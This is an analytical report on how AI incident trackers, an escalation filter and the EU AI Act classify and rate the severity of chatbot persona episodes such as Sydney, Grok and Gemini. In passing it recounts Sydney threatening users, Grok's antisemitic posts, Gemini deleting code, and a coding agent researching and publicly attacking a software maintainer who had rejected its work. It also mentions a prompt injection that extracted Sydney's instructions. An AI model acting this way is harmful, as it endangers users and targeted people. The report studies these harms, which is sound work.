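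Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting it, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Some of the optional criteria would be very useful for persona episodes, such as whether the training data or the model played a part and how to reproduce the behaviour. A developer could often supply those details, but newspapers seldom can. The method page still describes open submissions as under development, so for now the entries come from the news.

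The severity field's main options, from hazard to disaster, record both whether harm happened ("hazard" or "incident") and how bad it was or could be ("serious" or "disaster"), so they don't form a single ranking. For example, a near collision that could have killed a hundred people is a serious hazard, while a cut finger is an incident. The framework doesn't specify which ranks higher, so anyone sorting the records by severity has to decide.

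Reporters can select more than one option on the form, which partly solves the problem. However, the monitor's July 2025 entry on Grok lists the severity only as "AI incident", which repeats the label without indicating how bad the incident was.

Perset and colleagues described the monitor's own severity field differently, as "mostly related to physical harm", with hazard, injury and death as its values. That probably refers to an older scale, which the OECD used before November 2024 and which OECD's *Event Registry data* sets out. It had four classes:

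- death;
- serious but non-fatal physical injury;
- non-physical harm, whether psychological, financial or reputational, together with very minor injuries and anything else;
- hazard, meaning harm that had not happened.

The third severity class covered frightened or insulted users, bankrupt companies and minor injuries such as a grazed knee. It did not distinguish one night of distress from months of trauma. The model that assigned the classes was also fairly unreliable. It read only the sentence in which it had detected an incident and the next two. On the OECD's validation examples, it chose the right severity class 76% of the time and the right harm type 57% of the time. Accuracy on harm type matters more for persona episodes, because harm type was the only field that could separate psychological harm from financial loss.

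The newer options aren't restricted to physical harm. A reporter can record the user's fright by choosing "psychological" as the harm type, but it still gets the same severity as any other harm that falls short of "serious". The framework also has an optional field for quantifying harm, with options for deaths, injuries, economic losses, compensation and the number of people affected. It has no option for distress, so a reporter would have to choose "other" and write it in.

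The incident label covers a wide range of events. In September 2026 the monitor applied it to a case in Bengaluru in which a traffic camera mistook a guitar bag for a passenger without a helmet, leading to a 500-rupee fine for the rider. It applied the same label to an OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare system.

### The monitor's entries for the three episodes

The monitor has a clear entry for Grok, a partial one for Sydney and apparently none for Gemini. These gaps are only probable, because a search can miss an entry among nearly 18,000, especially when a language model wrote the titles.

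| Episode | Label | Harm type | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney: disclosure of its instructions | Incident | Reputational | Not shown |
| Sydney: threats to users and Roose's conversation | No entry found | | |
| Grok, July 2025 | Incident | Psychological, reputational, human or fundamental rights, public interest | AI incident |
| Gemini, summer 2025 | No entry found | | |

The only entry found from February 2023, OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023), concerns Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got the chatbot to reveal its code name, Sydney, and its internal rules. (A prompt injection is typed text that a chatbot follows as though it were an instruction from its developer.) The stated reason for the label is inconsistent. It first cites errors that "could lead to harm", which is the test for a hazard, but then calls the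 event an incident because of "direct harm caused by misinformation" and a possible loss of trust. It doesn't identify anyone who was misled.

The threats to von Hagen and Lazar, which the AI Incident Database treats as an incident in their own right, seem to be missing from the OECD monitor. Its older software may have missed them because it looked for a single sentence that linked two named entities, such as a company and a product, to an AI incident. Coverage of a long, strange conversation may not contain such a sentence. The monitor's models probably don't classify threats as harmless. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024) classes the later Copilot episode as an incident because users had received threatening messages, which it counts as psychological or emotional distress. The same reasoning would make Sydney's threats an incident.

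**Grok.** The monitor bases its label on Grok having published antisemitic statements and calls for violence reminiscent of the Holocaust, which "directly violates human rights and promotes harm to communities". It also treats the removal of the posts as a sign of real harm. The monitor assumes that the posts violated human rights, which is disputable, but harm to a community would support the same label.

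The rest of the entry fits the episode less well. It is dated 6 July, two days before Grok called itself MechaHitler, and its title and summary describe earlier posts about Democrats and Jewish film executives and do not mention Hitler. This would make sense if o3-mini wrote the summary before the most serious articles arrived. The stated reason mentions the Holocaust, but it is identical to the reason given for a single article in Israel Hayom on 9 July. The entry also includes a Turkish investigation into insults against President Erdoğan and a story about Grok misidentifying a clip from a *Hunger Games* film. The models labelled the film story an incident too, as misinformation that harms communities.

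Later coverage went into a second entry, so a count of entries will include part of the July episode twice. OECD's *Grok 4 AI Criticized for Biased and Harmful Outputs* (2025), dated 17 July, has the same four harm types and severity as the first entry. The reason given again includes antisemitic messages, along with xAI's lack of safety measures and transparency. The models labelled two of the page's three articles as incidents and the third, about a planned children's version called Baby Grok, as a hazard, so the entry's incident label is consistent with the majority rule.

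The press covered Gemini's insults to itself. The monitor's models may have classified the event as unrelated, especially if the coverage left out the deleted files. Or Event Registry may never have grouped the articles into an event with an AI tag. The method page mentions no public list of rejected events, so outsiders can't check which of these happened.

In a smaller episode in January 2024, the delivery company DPD switched off a customer-service chatbot that had sworn at a customer and written poems criticising the firm. OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) gives direct harm to the company's reputation as the reason for its label. This is the circular reading of the definitions, which counts a company's embarrassment as the harm. A model could just as easily have applied it to Google, which might have changed the result there. Whether a mild persona episode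 enters the monitor seems to depend a good deal on whether the coverage dwells on the company's embarrassment.

### The limits of news data

The OECD acknowledges in an overview of its work on incidents that those reported in the media are probably only a small subset of the total, and that many others never become public. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is rising relative to the rest, while coverage of others is intermittent or declining. Because these trends measure shares of press coverage, a theme can decline when journalists move on to something else, even if the failures continue at the same rate. A Ukrainian summary by NRAT, a repository of academic texts, describes press reports and court rulings as indirect indicators that can give a partial picture of the location and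 type of incidents.

Comparing incidents with the total volume of AI news doesn't remove the problem. A conference talk about the monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reported in January that the number of incidents was increasing but that their share of AI-related events was stable. By late September, according to the monitor's front page, incidents had "gone down as a share of all AI news". Either share would fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices, regardless of how chatbots behaved.

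For persona episodes the bias is probably large, because most conversations with chatbots are private. Before an exchange reaches the news, a user has to save and publish it, and a journalist has to find it interesting. Grok's posts were public from the start, and Roose writes for a newspaper. A monitor that uses only news reports could not have found Gupta's forum complaint about the early Bing chatbot.

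## How tracker severity scales rate offence, fright and embarrassment

Two scales have finer grades of harm than the OECD monitor's severity field, and both have been applied to cases from the AI Incident Database. CSET, the Georgetown centre, created one in 2021 and used it to rate 100 incidents. The MIT tracker applies a newer one to the entire database. Both have five levels starting at "negligible", but a chatbot's threat could get quite different ratings because CSET rated harm that nearly happened as if it had happened.

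### CSET's 2021 scale

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. The table gives the levels and counts from *CSETv0*, the first CSET taxonomy in the AI Incident Database.

| Level | Harm that occurred or, above negligible, nearly occurred | Incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties | 19 |
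| Moderate | Injuries without deaths, or a material effect on financial, property, social or political interests or civil liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A few people killed or gravely injured, or significant disruption of those interests across a region or country | 6 |
| Critical | Many people killed, or serious disruption of those interests nationally or globally | At most 1 |
| Unclear or unknown | | 16 |

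The count for "critical" is an inference because the database displays only the five most common values in each field, and here they account for 99 of the 100 incidents.

Because of the word "nearly", a self-driving car that almost drives into a crowd would get the same critical rating as one that kills many people. The severity rating therefore combines the harm an event did with the harm it could have done. A separate field records whether harm occurred, and annotators marked 41 incidents as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear, so users can't tell actual harm from potential harm in those 44.

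"Negligible" seems a likelier rating for Sydney's threats than "moderate". The negligible level covers "minor inconvenience or expense", which poorly describes a chatbot threatening to blackmail someone. The moderate level covers people who were "nearly injured", and an annotator could have argued that this includes psychological injury. That argument is weak, because nobody known to have received a threat came close to such an injury.

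Annotators apparently didn't always apply the levels as written. Eight of the 100 incidents involved a death, but at most seven have one of the two ratings that cover deaths. At least one fatal incident must have a lower rating or none.

CSETv0 had a category, psychological harm, that could cover fright. Annotators listed such harm, caused or nearly caused, in 18 incidents, one more than for harm to physical health or safety. But the scale is now mainly of historical interest, because the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* no longer includes it and the entries for Sydney, Grok and Gemini have no CSETv0 rating.

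### CSETv1 and intangible harm

CSET's second taxonomy, CSETv1, sorts harms without grading them. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) explains the framework behind it, which divides harm into tangible and intangible. A third party can observe and verify tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a dented car or lost income. Intangible harm generally can't be observed directly, even when its cause and its effects can. In the paper's example, a child sees a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker can see the video and the child's tears but not the harm itself, which could occur even if the child never cried.

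Offence, fright and embarrassment are all intangible in this sense, and CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. One case they discussed was an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football club that failed to broadcast a match because it kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would call this a disappointment, but others could argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress, which would make it a harm.

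For tangible harm, CSETv1 distinguishes harm events, near misses and harm issues, which are more remote possibilities of harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone later. CSET made no such distinction for intangible harm, partly because news reports seldom contain enough detail to draw one. An annotator can therefore record Grok's posts as detrimental content, a category that includes hate speech, without deciding whether they harmed anyone.

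The CSETv1 taxonomy has no category for fright or embarrassment. Hoffmann and Frase name psychological and reputational harm as types that other users could add to the framework, but for the AIID they chose three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment of protected groups, and harm to rights or democratic norms. These were frequent in the database, interested policymakers and were relatively easy to assess with confidence. This is a sensible way to get consistent data, but it means CSETv1 can't show whether chatbots are frightening more people than they used to.

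CSETv1 doesn't rate severity either. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread to future work and wrote that research on how to measure them was ongoing, "in particular for intangible harm". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* cover the sector and the system's autonomy, among other things, but not severity.

### The MIT scale

In 2025 Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, built the tool behind the MIT tracker and gave it a severity scale with measurable criteria. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) lists ten categories of harm, adapted from CSET's: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Each incident gets a rating from 1 to 5 in every category.

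The research group MIT FutureTech published criteria for all ten when it asked experts to forecast the harm from 24 AI risks. Three of the ten show how offence compares with more tangible harm.

| Level | Toxic or malicious content | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Negligible | None, up to moderately offensive content | None, up to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
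| 2 Minor | Highly offensive content, up to harmful misinformation affecting thousands | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | Targeted harassment, up to incitement to violence affecting thousands | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Large-scale coordinated attacks, up to mass radicalisation | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
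| 5 Catastrophic | Societal breakdown, up to a global breakdown of truth and trust | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The financial column is easy to apply, except that a gap at the top leaves a $50 billion loss without a level. The content column requires more judgement. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an insult is moderately or highly offensive, and that distinction alone determines whether it rates 1 or 2.

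It is also unclear whether the phrase "affecting thousands" applies only to incitement or to harassment as well. If it applies only to incitement, a threat against one named person could rate 3 as targeted harassment; otherwise it rates 2 at most. A presentation published by NIST, the US standards institute, adapts the scale and assumes that raters round ambiguous cases down, which would favour the lower rating.

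The content column suits offence better than fright. An antisemitic post does more damage when more people see it, so it makes sense for reach to raise the rating. But a message can frighten someone precisely because it is private and personal, and a two-hour conversation with one user has no reach.

### Fright and embarrassment on the MIT scale

The original ten categories did not include psychological harm, so a rater could record what the chatbot wrote as toxic content but not its effect on the reader. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that psychological distress didn't fit the scale's existing level descriptions.

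The tracker has since added a category for psychological harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists it among 13 categories, along with epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The addition is a clear improvement for persona episodes, but the written description of the scale has no criteria for the levels of psychological harm. Readers can't tell from it whether one sleepless night rates 1 or 2, or whether a higher rating requires a diagnosis.

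The scale also does not capture distress that builds up over many events. The tracker rates individual incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that this misses diffuse harms. If a chatbot slightly upset a million users, each incident could be rated negligible.

None of the 13 categories covers reputational harm. A company's embarrassment counts only if it leads to something the scale measures, such as direct financial loss, and a false accusation against a person counts mainly as toxic content. This avoids the circular reading of the OECD definitions, but it also leaves out damage to individuals' reputations. If an employer had believed Bing's chatbot when it linked the reporter Matt O'Brien to a murder, the harm to his reputation would have had no category of its own.

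"Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Roose's bad night would probably rate 1 for psychological harm, the same as an incident in which a warehouse robot crushed a box and upset nobody, so a reader can't tell the two apart from the score alone.

### From news reports to ratings

Mylius wrote in April 2025 that the tool sent two requests per incident to the latest version of Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The model summarised the reports, identified the harms in each category and classified the risk in response to the first request, then rated the severity of those harms in response to the second. It also wrote a short justification for every decision, which people can use to check the ratings.

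The second request contained only structured information about the reported harms, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original articles contributed to misclassifications. This is a reasonable way to rate harm, since a columnist's alarm shouldn't make a rude message count as more severe. But some of the most useful material on persona episodes is commentary. Connor Leahy's description of Sydney as a warning shot concerned what the system might do later, so it shouldn't affect a rating of harm already done. Roose's account is harder to separate, because his evidence of fright is in a column that also contains his opinions. If the first summary left out his trouble sleeping, the severity rating couldn't reflect it.

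The tracker's data later had three severity ratings for each type of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) says that "direct" severity is for harm recorded as directly associated with the incident, "indirect" is for secondary harm, and "inferred" is for further severity that the rater infers from the incident information. For Grok, the hateful posts would be direct harm. If a reader had then abused a Jewish neighbour because of them, that would presumably be indirect harm.

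The description by Giudici and colleagues doesn't establish whether the inferred rating covers harm that could have happened or harm that probably did happen but that no article mentioned, such as the cost of repairing a crashed car. Covering harm that could have happened would be useful because it would give near misses their own score.

### How reliable the ratings are

Paeth and colleagues regard some uncertainty about the severity and extent of harm as unavoidable in incident reporting, so no rater, human or machine, will get every case right. In spot checks in early 2025, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few differed by much more, sometimes because the articles were inconsistent or lacked detail. On a five-point scale, two points separate moderately offensive content from incitement to violence. Disagreements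 were more common in qualitative categories such as toxic content, which rely on how reports describe an event, than in categories with numbers to count.

By 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative said that the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as two independent human experts agree with each other, and that an article would follow. The evidence so far is a small pilot, described in the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of ten types of harm for each, giving 100 ratings per reviewer. They then discussed their differences and reached a consensus, and the team compared eight language models against it.

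Before that discussion, the reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The measure penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a 1 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 1 against a 2. A value of 0.31 is conventionally rated "fair", the second-lowest band above zero.

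A low kappa may make agreement sound worse than it is. Most incidents involve only a few of the ten types of harm, so most ratings are probably 1, and two people who nearly always give a 1 will often agree by chance, which kappa discounts. Suppose that two reviewers rate 100 cases. Both give a 1 in 87 cases and both give a 2 in three. In the other ten, one gives a 1 and the other a 2, with each reviewer giving the higher rating in five. They agree 90% of the time, but their kappa is only about 0.32. However, they agree on only three of the 13 cases in which either saw more than negligible harm, and persona episodes are likely to be among the doubtful cases.

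Several models agreed with the consensus at least as closely as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but the two comparisons aren't equivalent. A consensus reached through discussion should contain fewer mistakes than either reviewer's first attempt, which makes it easier to agree with. The pilot also covered only the ten original categories, so it provides no evidence about psychological harm. It included only ten incidents, which is very few, and the team planned a larger study.

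An episode's score may also change with the model or instructions used to rate it, even without new facts about the episode. Across the pilot's five taxonomies, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification on repeat runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tracker was using Claude Sonnet 4 at the time, and the team planned to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions.

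### Where offensive content falls

Giudici and colleagues analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, when it covered 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) had a rating of 1, or "negligible", and only ten had a 5. The "negligible" rating includes incidents that caused no loss, so not all 1,166 necessarily caused a loss.

Malicious content leaned further towards high direct ratings than any other category, even though offensive content does not physically injure people or take their money. Giudici and colleagues compared the categories using a measure called AIH, which rises as more incidents receive high ratings.

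| Category | AIH, direct ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious content | 0.3588 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 |
| Financial | 0.3063 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 |
| Physical | 0.2730 |
| Property | 0.2595 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 |

AIH is the area under a curve that plots the rank of each rating against the cumulative share of incidents, with the incidents ordered by rating. There are six possible ratings, because the data include a 0 as well as the published levels 1 to 5. If straight lines join the points, the area is (2r + 1)/12, where r is the average rating. A category in which every incident was rated 1 would therefore get 0.25, and one in which every incident was rated 2 would get about 0.42.

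By this calculation, malicious content's 0.3588 corresponds to an average rating of about 1.65, compared with 1.34 for financial harm and 1.14 for physical harm. Malicious content rated highest, but its average was still between negligible and minor. These averages are only a rough guide, since the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

Even that lead doesn't show that offensive content is worse than injury when each occurs, because the averages include every incident, whether or not the type of harm was present. Most AI incidents injure nobody, which lowers the physical average towards 1 however severe the few crashes are. Harmful content is present in many incidents, from deepfakes to propaganda, and that alone would raise its average. A fairer comparison would include only the incidents in which each type of harm occurred, but the shared "negligible" level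 makes those hard to identify.

The high content ratings may also have little to do with chatbots losing their character. The tracker listed 567 of the incidents under malicious actors, meaning people using AI to do harm, and 243 under discrimination and toxicity, which includes Sydney's threats and Grok's posts. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Giudici and colleagues didn't report content ratings for each group, so the share of high ratings that comes from persona episodes is unknown.

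The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports that ratings for toxic and malicious content rose over seven years, with fewer incidents rated negligible each year. This too could have happened because more deepfakes entered the database, even if chatbots behaved the same.

Malicious content again ranks first in the indirect ratings. In the inferred ratings, financial harm ranks above malicious content, at 0.3678 to 0.3588, perhaps because articles often imply a loss without giving a sum.

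Giudici and colleagues also calculated two indices that combine all three kinds of rating, and both rank environmental harm first and malicious content last. The indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels, so the low rank of malicious content isn't evidence that offensive content is mild. Environmental harm ranks first because nearly all its ratings are at the same level, 1. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity. They also suggest that it may help identify categories that deserve closer examination, which is hard to accept for environmental harm.

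### Scores for the three episodes

The AI Incident Database's entries for Sydney, Grok and Gemini include the tracker's risk classification but no severity score. The ratings below come from applying the published criteria by hand to the facts of each episode, and aren't the tracker's own. Psychological harm has no published criteria, so it is rated here using the levels for physical harm. Distress that needs no treatment counts as a minor injury (1), and a serious psychological injury counts as a 2. Sydney has two rows because the database split that episode into two incidents.

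| Episode | Toxic content | Psychological harm | Property damage | Highest rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney: threats to users | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sydney: Roose's conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok, July 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini, summer 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sydney's threats are the hardest to rate. The AI Incident Database quotes Sydney telling von Hagen, "My rules are more important than not harming you". This targets a particular person, which suggests a 3. But it was one exchange in a private window, and von Hagen made it public himself, so rounding down to "highly offensive" seems right. Someone who thinks every level above 1 requires thousands of victims would give it a 1.

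The most memorable content in Roose's column barely affects the severity rating. The conversation was more eerie than offensive, and the declarations of love were unpleasant but hardly toxic on a scale that runs up to incitement. The passages about engineered viruses and nuclear codes don't raise the rating because the scale measures harm that occurred.

Grok's posts meet the criteria for a 3 fairly well. One report in the AI Incident Database describes calls to round up people with "certain surnames" and eliminate them, and because the posts were public, it is safe to assume that thousands of people saw them. A cautious rater could still choose 2 because, as far as anyone knows, the replies incited nobody. A 4 would require something like a coordinated attack or mass radicalisation, and nothing like that followed. Grok might also get a 2 for differential treatment, since level 2 starts at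 clear discrimination.

Gemini gets a 1 throughout. It directed its insults at itself, and the code it reportedly deleted was almost certainly worth less than $10,000. PC Gamer reproduces some evidence of fright, a Reddit post headed "I am actually terrified" by a user who had left Gemini to fix a program and returned to a long log of self-abuse. The heading may well be a joke, and even if the user meant it, nothing suggests a lasting injury.

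The tracker's own scores could be higher than these. One example that Giudici and colleagues print is the database's first incident, about unsuitable videos in YouTube's app for children. It has a 3 for direct malicious content, although showing a child the wrong video is neither harassment nor incitement. If the model applies the category as loosely to chatbots, Sydney's threats would also get a 3. Its ratings of physical harm seem closer to the written criteria. An incident that harmed airline passengers and crew, evidently the Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people, has a 4.

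The "highest rating" column needs careful reading, because a 3 for content is very different from a 3 for physical harm. Mylius wrote that the levels aren't equivalent across categories and only measure relative severity within each one. However, MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level when a risk could cause several types of harm, and the tracker lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category. In a list sorted this way, Grok's posts would rank alongside an accident that killed 50 people, and Roose's conversation would rank alongside incidents that harmed nobody.

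These ratings could change if the same chatbot words affected the user differently. If Copilot's "I don't care if you live or die" had put the user who claimed to have PTSD in hospital, the exchange would rate at least 2 for psychological harm on the borrowed criteria. If the user had died, it would rate 3 for physical harm.

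## How thresholds and reporting laws filter out low scores

An episode remains in a public database even with a severity score of 1 or 2. Anyone can still look up Roose's conversation in the AI Incident Database. The score matters only when somebody filters by it, such as a researcher who sorts the MIT tracker by highest rating and reads the first fifty entries, or a government office that looks only at events rated 4 or 5. Reporting laws also filter events, but by written definitions of harm instead of numbers. They take effect earlier, because a company doesn't have to tell the regulator about an event that doesn't meet the definition.

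### A filter tried on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed a filter for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then tested it on ten cases. It has three outcomes: escalate (countries need to coordinate), alert (they should share information or offer help) and discard. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. Causation: AI was a cause of the incident.
2. Scope: no existing legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.
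3. Immediate escalation: the incident involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a developer losing control of its system.
4. Pattern: the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones within a set period. If so, the assessor treats them as a single case.
5. Harm: harm of a recognised type has occurred and has reached level 4 or 5.
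6. Spread: containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. Irreversibility: permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. Near miss: a narrowly averted incident has revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries.

An incident escalates if it meets the immediate-escalation criterion, even if no one has been hurt yet. It also escalates if its harm reaches level 4 and it spreads across borders. A near miss, or a less severe incident that matters to several countries, produces an alert.

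For each case, Gomez and colleagues asked whether the filter would have escalated it, at which criterion, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change.

| Outcome | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Claude Code; mass production of non-consensual sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; the seeding of AI training data with disinformation |
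| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The filter worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, such as the espionage. The psychological harm case was more difficult because it did not centre on a single episode. It was based on OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, and on reports of hospitalisations and deaths. Nobody can tell from one conversation whether the user would have become ill without the chatbot.

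The case and the deepfakes each reached level 3 in several harm categories and level 4 in none. The filter checks each category separately and has no rule for combining them, so several 3s count no more than a single 3.

Under the pattern criterion, the assessors escalated both cases by treating the individually minor interactions as one cluster and judging the severity of the whole. This is an improvement, but it relies on judgement more than it seems to. The scale's written levels don't cover distress or loss of dignity, so the score of 4 must have come at least partly from the assessors' own judgement of the total. They defend the score by pointing out that regulators had treated both harms as severe. That is reasonable evidence, but a filter that depends on regulators reacting first won't give them much warning.

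Ten cases are also too few to estimate how often the filter would miss one that deserved escalation, and nobody had independently established which of the ten did. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the sample can't represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might decide differently.

None of the ten is a typical persona episode. The closest is the coding agent, which got an alert after it researched the maintainer by itself and attacked him in public. On the same criteria, Grok's posts of July 2025 would probably get an alert too, since at least two countries took action against the chatbot. Sydney's threats would get one only if an assessor saw them as a narrowly averted injury, and Gemini's self-abuse would almost certainly be discarded. These results are sensible for a filter meant to decide when governments should coordinate.

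### One episode, then twenty

A made-up case shows how much the filtering rule matters. Suppose a chatbot harasses a user in public posts that thousands of people read, and she needs treatment for the psychological injury. A rater gives the episode 3 for toxic content, 2 for psychological harm and 1 in the other 11 categories of the MIT scale. Over the next month, 19 more users of the same model family have the same experience. The filter should pass anything equivalent to a 4.

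| Rule | One episode | Twenty episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score, cut-off 4 | 3: filtered out | 3 each time: all filtered out |
| Steps above "negligible", cut-off 3 | 2 + 1 = 3: passes | Twenty separate passes |
| Estimated size of harm, each level 100 times the last | 1% of a level 4: filtered out | 20% of a level 4 if pooled: filtered out |
| Grouping by shared cause | Nothing to group | One case, which needs a new rating |

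The highest-score filter would discard these episodes whether there were twenty or two thousand, because it applies to each episode separately. Lowering the cut-off to 3 would let them all through, along with every accident with 1 to 99 casualties, but nothing would show that the chatbot episodes were related.

The simplest combined score counts steps above "negligible". A 4 counts as three steps, as does a 3 plus a 2, so the episode passes. But an incident with three unrelated 2s would also pass, and those could be fairly trivial. The rule treats all steps as the same size, whereas in the MIT scale's financial column, levels 3 and 4 each start at 100 times the loss of the level below.

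The table's third rule applies that factor of 100 literally. If a level 2 counts as 100 units of harm, a level 3 counts as 10,000 and a level 4 as 1,000,000. The episode comes to 10,100 units, so the psychological injury adds almost nothing to the toxic content. Twenty episodes come to 202,000 units, and it takes 100 episodes to reach a level 4. Toxic content can't really be measured in units like this, but the calculation shows that "combine the scores" is an incomplete instruction. An average would obscure the episode even more, since a 3, a 2 and eleven 1s average about 1.2.

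Grouping turns the twenty episodes into one case, which someone then has to rate. On the published criteria, toxic content would probably stay at 3, because level 4 starts at large-scale coordinated attacks and a chatbot malfunction isn't one. Psychological harm might rise to 3 if twenty treated injuries count the same as twenty casualties. The group would therefore still miss the cut-off unless the assessor made an overall judgement, as Gomez and colleagues did, or the rule had a separate trigger, such as ten episodes with the same cause in a month.

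Even without such a trigger, grouping is the only one of these rules that makes anyone look at the twenty episodes together. Grouping requires knowing the cause. A shared model family is a clue, but episodes from one family could have different causes, such as a bad system prompt at one company and a looping bug at another.

### Serious incidents in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses a definition where a tracker would use a score. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

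- (a) a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's list is close to the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, but two differences matter for persona episodes. The Act leaves out the OECD's category of serious harm to communities, which is where Grok's attack on Jews as a group would fit most easily. But the OECD counts only serious violations of rights, and point (c) of the Act doesn't have that limit.

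The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the reporting deadlines. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and before a final deadline counted from when it becomes aware of the incident.

| Type of serious incident | Final limit |
| --- | --- |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
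| Death | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. After a persona episode, such changes could include rewriting the system prompt, which is the first fix a company would be inclined to try.

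A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the event must also be a serious incident, so the words "likely to harm" don't by themselves make an event reportable before anyone is hurt. The shorter deadline for widespread infringements applies only to events that already meet the definition of a serious incident.

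Article 73's incident-reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on credit. A general-purpose chatbot isn't normally one of them. Even for high-risk systems, the duty is mostly not yet in effect, because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules in July 2026. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 isn't listed among the delayed provisions, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the list does include the rules that make a system high-risk, and the law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the duties that lawmakers agreed to postpone.

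### What the draft guidance requires for mental harm

The draft guidance is still useful because it is the Commission's most detailed account of what "serious" means. Under it, a psychological disease is serious if it prevents a person from carrying out significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. A condition that requires hospital treatment also counts, but one sleepless night falls well short of either standard.

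The draft gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction. A persona episode therefore easily meets the first half of the definition of a serious incident, but not the second, which requires harm. The Act doesn't require reports of incidents that aren't serious.

Point (c) has no severity test for rights infringements, but the European Commission supplies one. It says that only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale" should be reportable. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit scorer that excludes certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. Causation covers only the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Companies could hardly use this limit to exclude Roose's questions about a shadow self,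 because users had been provoking chatbots since at least Tay in 2016.

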